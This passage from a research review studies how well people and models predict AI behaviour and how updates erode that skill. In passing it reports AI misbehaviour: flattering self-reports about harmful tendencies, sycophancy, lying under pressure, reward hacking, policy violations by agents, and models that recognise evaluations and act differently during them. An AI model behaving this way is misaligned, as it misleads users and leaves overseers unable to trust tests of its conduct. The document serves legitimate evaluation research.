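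Explanations also sometimes led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading. This happened in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the target model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve into the men.

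Much of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Across the five families, 88% to 95% of the benefit remained. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the part that was lost, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The part that remained matters more for predicting a model, and it suggests that the predictors mostly needed a sensible account of how a capable model would weigh up this kind of record.

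All the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were models. The same formula gives Hong and Roth's human volunteers an NSG of about 5%, well below Mayne and colleagues' range. But the inputs may explain this gap better than the difference between people and machines. Hase and Bansal's students had an NSG of about 38% when they used LIME explanations on income records. Explanations seem to help most on records with a handful of features, whether a person or a model reads them.

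### Tools that read a model's activations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help a machine predictor. To get realistic questions, they built CHIVE, a pipeline in which AI agents find odd behaviour and run experiments on its causes. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
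2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in various ways, usually 5 to 15, and reruns the target model to see how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model about what the arithmetic did.

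Each experiment becomes a claim that a specific edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the claims in between. A predictor reads the original conversation and the claim, then states the probability that the claim is true. The correct answer comes from rerunning the target model, so it doesn't depend on whether the investigator's explanation was right.

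The main score is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It measures how well a predictor ranks true claims above false ones. Let p⁺ be the probability the predictor gave to a randomly chosen true claim and p⁻ the probability it gave to a randomly chosen false one. Then

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻).

Suppose a predictor assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two true claims, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two false ones. The true claim has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs of one true and one false claim, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but would change the Brier score.

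Some predictors could also query one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answers questions about the target model's internal activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labelled features. The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
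|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini much worse at predicting. More tool calls, different prompts and a second target model didn't change the result.

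The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 said more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the conversation. They explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 true claims that the researchers examined.

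Karvonen and colleagues note several limits to this finding. Their test is a proxy, since anyone who can run the target model could try the edit and see what happens. They allowed the tools only to read activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. Most of the behaviour was fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal traces. Developers often use these tools to investigate what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was hiding something, rather than what would have changed its answer. The researchers still think the tools can be valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

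The result also may not hold for people. The descriptions may have been redundant only because Opus 4.8 had read the conversation thoroughly. A person who skims several pages might benefit from a tool that points to the relevant word, or might get lost in its output.

In another experiment in the same paper, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models that had to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they described specific effects confidently and were often wrong. Since explanations can help one language model and mislead another, it is risky to assume that people would respond like either of them.

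### Asking the model, or looking at other models

A much simpler way to predict a model's behaviour is to ask it what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on 12 model versions with nine sets of behavioural tests, covering behaviours including bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules. For sycophancy, for instance, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user objected. They then checked whether various predictions identified the subjects where the model did this most often.

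Their score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Predicting the same rate every time also scores 0.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
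| The model's prediction about itself after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The best predictor was the average behaviour of other models, which requires no questions to the target model. Comparing it with self-reports is unfair, because the average comes from real measurements in the same situations, while a self-report is based only on a description of them. Blandfort and Pawar use the average to separate what models have in common from what is particular to one of them. In fairer comparisons, where the questions differed only in whom they were about, models still did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

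The one effect of asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, was to lower the rate it reported by 15 percentage points on behaviour where a high rate is harmful. So a user who asks a chatbot whether it would do something harmful will tend to get a flattering answer, and would learn at least as much by asking about chatbots in general.

Human studies could compare people's predictions with the average behaviour of other models, as well as with a constant guess. How well that average predicts a particular model depends on the behaviour. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but −0.09 on one test of whether agents break the policies they work under. Someone who predicts reward hacking well may only know which situations lead most models to do it. Predicting policy violations equally well would be much better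 evidence that they know the particular model.

### Forecasters trained on the model's behaviour

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained predictors on examples of the target model's behaviour, which the predictors described so far did not have. Their targets were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. From a single run of the target model, the predictor had to predict how often the model would give the same answer if run again, and how much removing each part of the prompt would change its answer. To get the correct values for training, the researchers ran the target model ten times on each prompt, and ten more times with each part removed.

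The forecaster started as a copy of the target model and was trained on many runs paired with these values. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 received the same runs but no training. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual values for the target model Qwen3.5-2B.

| Predictor | Effect of removing part of the prompt | Chance of repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.653 | 0.740 |
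| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.417 | 0.224 |

The trained forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power that the researchers estimate the large models used. Levy and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. The evidence for this is good for repeated answers, where the forecaster's correlation with another target model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, fell from 0.568 to 0.316 when it was trained without the reasoning. For removed parts of the prompt, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so nearly all the useful information was in the prompt and the answer.

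Levy and colleagues describe both people and general language models as "naive" readers, who take the reasoning at face value, but they tested only the models. They justify this partly by citing reports that such models read at least as well as people, but reading well is a different skill from anticipating a model's behaviour.

The experiment resembles feedback training, with the forecaster in place of the Vicki workers. It shows that practice on a reasoning model's runs can greatly improve a machine predictor. It doesn't show that people would fail with the same practice, because nobody gave it to them. A person couldn't get through as many examples, but the workers who practised on Vicki needed only 50 photographs. A trained forecaster also doesn't always beat an untrained model. On a related test, judging whether a hint had changed the answer, Opus 4.6 scored 0.768 without training. A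 forecaster trained only for that test scored 0.732, and one trained first on removed parts of prompts scored 0.800.

### Predicting a model before it has been trained

In all these studies the target model already existed, and the predictor usually saw some of its behaviour. It is harder to predict what a model will do after training that hasn't happened yet. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this with fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning on examples with a narrow flaw, such as flattering business advice, sometimes makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment.

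The forecaster receives a description of the target model, examples from the fine-tuning dataset and a definition of one failure, such as deception. It estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make this failure significantly more common. Chen and colleagues built over 5,000 such questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. They found the answers by fine-tuning the models and giving them multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each. They reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, to imitate forecasting a new model's behaviour from that of weaker ones.

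The 17 language models that forecast directly from the prompt did poorly. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so the worst did no better than guessing. Target models that forecast their own future scored 0.448. Similar models had reached about 0.8 on the CHIVE claims. The two tests differ in many ways, but the gap is consistent with forecasting being harder before training.

Chen and colleagues did much better by splitting the problem up. Their decomposed forecaster uses four numbers:

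- α, how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- γ, a language model's rating of how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure;
- B, the highest such rating for any failure;
- b, how often the target model already chooses the misaligned option.

A logistic regression combines them into a probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b.

The forecaster learned the weights w from the weaker models' results. It reached an AUROC of 0.801, so about 80% of the time it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't.

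GPT-5.6 Sol reached an AUROC of 0.785 when its prompt included the same four numbers, so the numbers account for most of the improvement in ranking. But its probabilities were much less accurate than the regression's, with a Brier score of 0.206 compared with 0.134. The failure emerged in about 22% of test cases, and always forecasting that rate would score about 0.172. Relative to that constant forecast, the regression has a skill score of about 0.22, while GPT-5.6 Sol's is negative. An AUROC of 0.801 can therefore overstate how useful the forecasts would be in practice. The outcomes are also answers to multiple-choice questions, and when the researchers used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

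### Expert expectations about training

Predicting the results of ordinary machine learning experiments is a similar problem. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing a working program, such as adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions. Five language models that were recent as of October 2026 predicted the new score from the code and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they accounted for about half of the variation in the actual results. It underestimated large changes, typically predicting a change of about 1.2 units when the real change was 2.

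The 82% may slightly overstate the ability to foresee results. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to lower the score, to get a mix of outcomes, so a predictor could do fairly well by recognising what an idea was meant to do. This wouldn't always work, because the ideas often had the opposite of their intended effect.

Neither study compares the models with people on its own questions. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models matched or beat human forecasters, but that work doesn't show how well people would do on their benchmark. They also describe emergent misalignment as unexpected, but that doesn't measure what researchers expected. People who already know a result tend to misremember how likely they thought it was, so their expectations have to be recorded before they learn the result.

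For an expert baseline, researchers could show fine-tuning specialists the same dataset samples and ask for probabilities before running the training. They could also give half of the specialists the rate at which each failure emerged in the past. This would show whether experts rank cases much better with these rates, as GPT-5.6 Sol does, and whether they can beat the constant forecast of 22%. Researchers could also ask how confident the specialists are in each forecast, since the scientists in Sehwag and colleagues' study knew fairly well which of their predictions to trust.

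### From machine results to the human baseline

If an explanation makes a machine predictor more accurate, it must contain information useful for prediction. People may still be unable to use that information, as happened in Arora and colleagues' study with word weights that closely imitated BERT. An explanation that helps machines is therefore worth testing on people, but the size of the machines' gain doesn't reliably predict how much it will help them.

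A tool that doesn't help a language model predict behaviour may still help people, because the benefit depends on what the predictor could already work out without it, and people may miss different things. The workers who practised on Vicki beat most of the neural networks built for the same task, and Hong and Roth's volunteers beat the stronger judge on several types of question. Karvonen and colleagues' result makes a large benefit to people unlikely, because the tools' outputs so rarely identified the cause of the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

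One compromise is to collect a small number of human predictions and use a machine's predictions to fill in the rest. How well this works depends on how closely the machine's errors match people's. If ρ is the correlation between a machine being right and a person being right on the same question, even unlimited machine predictions reduce the number of human predictions needed for a given precision by at most a fraction ρ². Hong and Roth's 60.1% agreement implies a ρ of roughly 0.12 to 0.26, if the judge was right on between 40% and 70% of the questions. The maximum reduction would then be about 2% to 7%, so a study that needed 1,000 human predictions would still need at least 930.

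A machine predictor that matched people more closely could save much more, reaching 64% at a correlation of 0.8. Developers could try to build one by training a language model to reproduce people's predictions, including their mistakes, rather than the target model's outputs. Vafa and colleagues took a step towards this when they used BERT to estimate when people change their beliefs about a model. The training data would have to come from people, and researchers would need to recheck the match for each new kind of explanation.

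## How long a gain lasts and how far it carries

People who have learned to predict a model can lose the benefit if they forget what they learned, if they face inputs it doesn't cover, or if the model changes and what they learned is no longer true.

Retention is the share of a gain that remains after time has passed:

retention = (T₂ − U₂) / (T₁ − U₁).

Retention is trained people's lead in accuracy over untrained people after a delay, divided by their lead straight after training. If trained people lead by 30 points at first and by 12 points a month later, retention is 40%. The untrained group also needs a later test, because people can learn about a popular model in the meantime by using it. Transfer is the share of a gain that carries over to other inputs or models. It is calculated the same way, but with the lead on the new inputs or the new model as the numerator.

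A test given straight after practice doesn't fully measure how long a gain lasts or how far it carries. The workers who practised on Vicki did well in such a test, but they might have forgotten what they learned within a week, or found it useless for a different question or a later version of Vicki.

### Forgetting

No published study appears to have retested people's predictions of an AI system after days or weeks. The closest evidence comes from training in other kinds of judgement, so it applies only by analogy.

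Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, taught 524 people to tell real photographs of faces from AI-generated ones. Each person saw fakes from one of five image generators. Participants took a test, watched a short video about typical flaws such as mismatched earrings, did practice questions with explanations, and took a second test with new images. Five months later, 342 of them repeated the second test without seeing the training materials again.

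The researchers made 20 comparisons between the two occasions, covering each combination of generator, type of training and test format. Average accuracy changed by between −7.3 and +6.4 points, and none of the declines was statistically significant. The largest decline was from 76.3% to 69.0%, in a condition where people had averaged 62.0% before training. They would have kept about half of their gain, though the 62.0% includes people who didn't return. With only about 34 people in each group, a single comparison could easily miss a loss of several points, but there is no sign of a large loss overall.

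The main weakness is that the delayed test reused images from the earlier one. Participants also judged 20 new images and showed a similar pattern, but Guo and colleagues treat this result as descriptive because they hadn't matched the new images to the old ones. The study had no untrained group, so some of the lasting skill may have come from seeing AI-generated faces elsewhere. A third of participants dropped out, and they may have remembered less than those who came back.

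*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), by contrast, reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at recognising it. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with the chatbot, and then judged new items alone. They did this at the start, after two weeks and after four.

The difference may be because the face training gave people a few reusable cues, while the chatbot helped them with particular news stories. Five months after the face training, 74% of participants said they still looked for an overly perfect, idealised style. If this explanation is right, people should remember a simple rule about a model, such as Vicki's tendency to name the dominant colour in a picture, better than its individual answers.

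### New items and new kinds of task

A new question is a larger change of input than a new photograph with a familiar question, and a new task, such as writing captions, is larger still. How far a gain carries depends on what people have learned. Knowing that Vicki answers questions about the time with words like "daytime" doesn't help anyone predict what colour it will call an umbrella, but knowing that it relies on the general look of a scene could help with both. The Vicki experiment can't show which of these the workers learned, because each of them saw only one question.

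The available evidence suggests that gains can be narrow. Practice on montages of Vicki's answers carried over poorly to single photographs, and Stringham and colleagues' lessons about GPT-3.5-turbo made people worse at predicting it in some subjects.

Gains from training can also fail to carry over in machine predictors. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four language models on records of their own behaviour. Training on how often a model behaved a certain way in various situations improved its reports of those rates, but not its predictions when it was shown the exact test items. Training on single prompts improved predictions for single prompts but not for general tendencies. People may generalise better, but to find out, researchers would need to test them on kinds of input they hadn't practised.

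Practice inputs can also differ from ordinary ones in ways people don't notice. A model that suspects it is being tested may act differently in ordinary use. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

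A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act differently as a result. LessWrong blogger cheema (2026) discusses a more direct measure from Anthropic's own audits in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge found internal evidence that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. However, cheema says Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

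If people practised on audits like these, they would learn how the model acts when it suspects a test, which may differ from how it acts in real use. New items from the same audit wouldn't expose the problem, because the model would probably suspect those too. The problem is likely to be small for general-knowledge questions, which have the same right answer in both settings. It could be serious for predictions about deception or rule-breaking, so a test of those predictions should include situations from real use.

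### What an update does to people's predictions

Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked whether people's knowledge of an AI system becomes outdated as the system improves. In informal studies, they found that skill at predicting one visual question answering model carried over to another. They give no figures and don't name the second model, so this is weak evidence. They recommend a new familiarisation stage with every major update.

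Some of the gain could plausibly carry over to other models, because many of Vicki's habits come from its training data. When asked the colour of a banana, Vicki often answers "yellow" regardless of the picture. The researchers also trace its preference for "yes" in yes/no questions, and "white" in colour questions, to biases in the dataset. Another model trained on the same dataset would probably learn similar habits.

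An update can also make people's knowledge misleading. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI system's advice about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the system with one that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may follow bad advice that the old system wouldn't have given.

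They tested this with a game in which Mechanical Turk workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

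Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the update introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, and workers earned more than they would have without an update. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before. These workers earned less than with the old, less accurate Marvin because they had to learn its weak points again.

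Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

C = (inputs that both versions get right) / (inputs that the old version gets right).

C is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. The researchers retrained two kinds of classifier on three real datasets, covering reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. Accuracy improved every time, but C ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Most product updates probably involve a smaller change than a 25-fold increase in training data. Developers can raise C by penalising new errors during training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

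A small rise in accuracy can hide a large change in which inputs a model gets wrong. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 questions, the new one is right on 85, and both are right on 70. The new version has fixed 15 errors and introduced 10. Someone who knew exactly which questions the old version failed, and expected the new one to fail the same ones, would predict 75 results correctly, fewer than the 85 they would get by always predicting success.

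Even a fully compatible update would make some of this person's predictions wrong. If the new version kept all 80 correct answers and fixed 5 errors, they would predict 95 questions correctly and wrongly expect failure on the other 5. In the Marvin game, this mistake has little effect on pay, because a worker who distrusts a correct recommendation misses out on only 4 cents. A failure prediction test would count it as a full error. An update can therefore help people who work with a model and still lower the accuracy of people who have learned to predict it.

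The effect may also vary between users. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that an update can improve overall performance while making the system worse for particular people. Adjusting the training penalty to individual users improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

### Whether people notice the change

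People can correct outdated expectations only if they realise that they need to. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people use facial recognition to search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, each using either a 2017 model or a 2021 model, chosen at random. After every search except the first, they judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

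Participants were right 48.87% of the time, which is about chance. They reported a change in 57% of cases where there was one and in 62% of cases where there wasn't. Their low accuracy is surprising because the older model returned an average of 378 results per search and the newer one only 20. But they had little experience of either model, and the portrait changed between most searches, which could also explain a difference in results.

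Regular users sometimes notice when an update changes a system's behaviour. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who felt that its personality had changed after updates. Some tried to "re-train" it through feedback on its replies, but the next major update undid their work.

Knowing about an update may encourage people to relearn. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Users settled into habits of phrasing within a few sessions, and phrases from their early conversations recurred 5 to 50 times more often than others. They began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which they knew was a different model because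 they had chosen it through a separate entrance on the website. The study measured how people phrased their requests, not what replies they expected, so it only suggests that their expectations also became more flexible.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.1 also lets all users look for security flaws in source code, which Fable 5 restricted. Someone who had learned what Fable 5 would refuse would therefore get some predictions about Fable 5.1 wrong. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so people need to know which product they are predicting as well as which model. Behaviour can also depend on settings. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered one kind of question about its own past behaviour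 with reasoning switched on but refused with it switched off.

Anthropic published that system card on 1 September 2026 and had published another, for version 5.2, by mid-November. Guo and colleagues' participants kept most of their skill for five months. If skill at predicting a chatbot lasts about as long, the developer may replace the model before people have forgotten much about it.

### Shared tendencies and individual quirks

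Knowledge of tendencies that most language models share should survive updates better than knowledge of one model's quirks. Models learn from similar text and go through similar training, so they have many tendencies in common, and whatever produced a shared tendency probably still applies to a new version. A quirk of one model may have a more accidental cause that the next round of training removes. If this is right, people who want lasting skill should study what models have in common.

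How much there is to learn this way depends on the behaviour. The average behaviour of other models was the best predictor of a model in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. They also estimated how much of a model's behaviour this average leaves unexplained:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)².

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 0.04 for which school and university subjects a model does poorly in, 0.10 for reward hacking, and up to 0.97 for when an agent breaks the policies it works under. Someone with general knowledge of language models could therefore predict which subjects a new model is likely to do poorly in, but almost nothing about when it will break a policy. The researchers use these figures to rank behaviours and warn that the estimates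 depend on which models they compared.

Knowledge of shared tendencies may also be less useful at first than knowledge of a particular system. Guo and colleagues trained some participants on flaws from all five image generators and others only on the generator they would face. Among people who judged single images from GPT-5, general training barely changed accuracy, from 75.1% to 75.7%, while specific training raised it from 82.0% to 93.9%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, general training lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%, as people mistook more real photographs for fakes.

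Whether it is more useful to know one model's quirks or the tendencies that models share depends on how many updates the knowledge has to last. Suppose knowing the quirks raises accuracy by 12 points and this gain halves with each update, while knowing the shared tendencies raises accuracy by 5 points and this gain shrinks by a tenth. Knowing the quirks still helps more after one update (6 points against 4.5) but helps less after two (3 points against about 4).

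The main objection is that more capable models may have less in common with the ones people learned on. Some shared tendencies are just shared weaknesses. Visual question answering models of Vicki's time were generally poor at counting, so someone who learned this could have predicted many of them, but would probably underestimate today's models. Several of the frontier models that Blandfort and Pawar tested showed almost no variation in some tests of agents, so knowing when weaker models misbehave would be little help in predicting them. (They may have behaved well partly because they recognised the tests.)

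There is also some evidence against the objection. On four sets of single-question tests, frontier models' predictions about themselves matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched the frontier models' own. This suggests that models of different ability still have a good deal in common, at least on simple tasks. But all of these models were in use at the same time, so researchers would need to compare successive generations to find out how long shared tendencies last.

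### A test of durability

One experiment could measure all three kinds of loss. It needs two versions of a language model, preferably with open weights so that the developer can't alter or withdraw the older one halfway through. It also needs two kinds of input, such as yes/no questions about everyday facts and requests that the model might refuse. Researchers would record both versions' answers to all the inputs and then proceed as follows:

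1. Randomly assign people to practise predicting the old version's answers to factual questions, either with feedback or without it.
2. Test half of each group immediately and the other half after a month, with no feedback during the test.
3. In each test, have people predict both versions on new factual questions and on requests, and tell them which version they are predicting.

The immediate and delayed tests should involve different people because taking a test is also practice. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), which proposes a model of how people learn from checking an AI assistant's claims, recommends an unaided test at the end of practice to separate a failure to learn from a failure to retain, but counts that test as further practice. If the same people took both tests, the first might help them remember and make retention look better than it is.

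Researchers would compare the trained and untrained groups in each part of the test, because the new version may simply be easier to predict, for example if it rarely refuses.

With 100 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would have about an 85% chance of detecting a six-point fall in the trained group's lead between the immediate and delayed tests. This assumes that each person makes 40 predictions in each part and that individual scores vary by about ten points. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the face study, researchers would need to recruit about 510 in total.

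The pattern of results would show why a gain had disappeared.

| Where the trained group loses its lead | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, old version, only after a month | people forgot | refresher sessions |
| Requests, old version, even in the immediate test | what they learned was too narrow | practice on more kinds of input |
| Factual questions, new version, even in the immediate test | the model changed | new practice after each update |

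The strongest evidence that the gain lasts would be a clear lead for the trained group after a month on requests to the new version, which combines all three challenges. Researchers could decide in advance that this lead must be at least half the group's immediate lead on factual questions to the old version. The gain would fail this test if the lead were close to zero, with a margin of error small enough to rule out the required size. A worse result would be trained people doing less well than untrained ones, which would mean they were applying outdated rules. If the lead lasted a month on the old version but didn't carry over to the new one, training would still be worthwhile for people who can keep using the same model.

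A third group could practise on several models instead of only the old version. If knowledge of shared tendencies lasts longer, this group should do worse than the specialists on the old version but better on the new one. Repeating the test with later, more capable versions would show whether that advantage shrinks, as it should if the objection is right.
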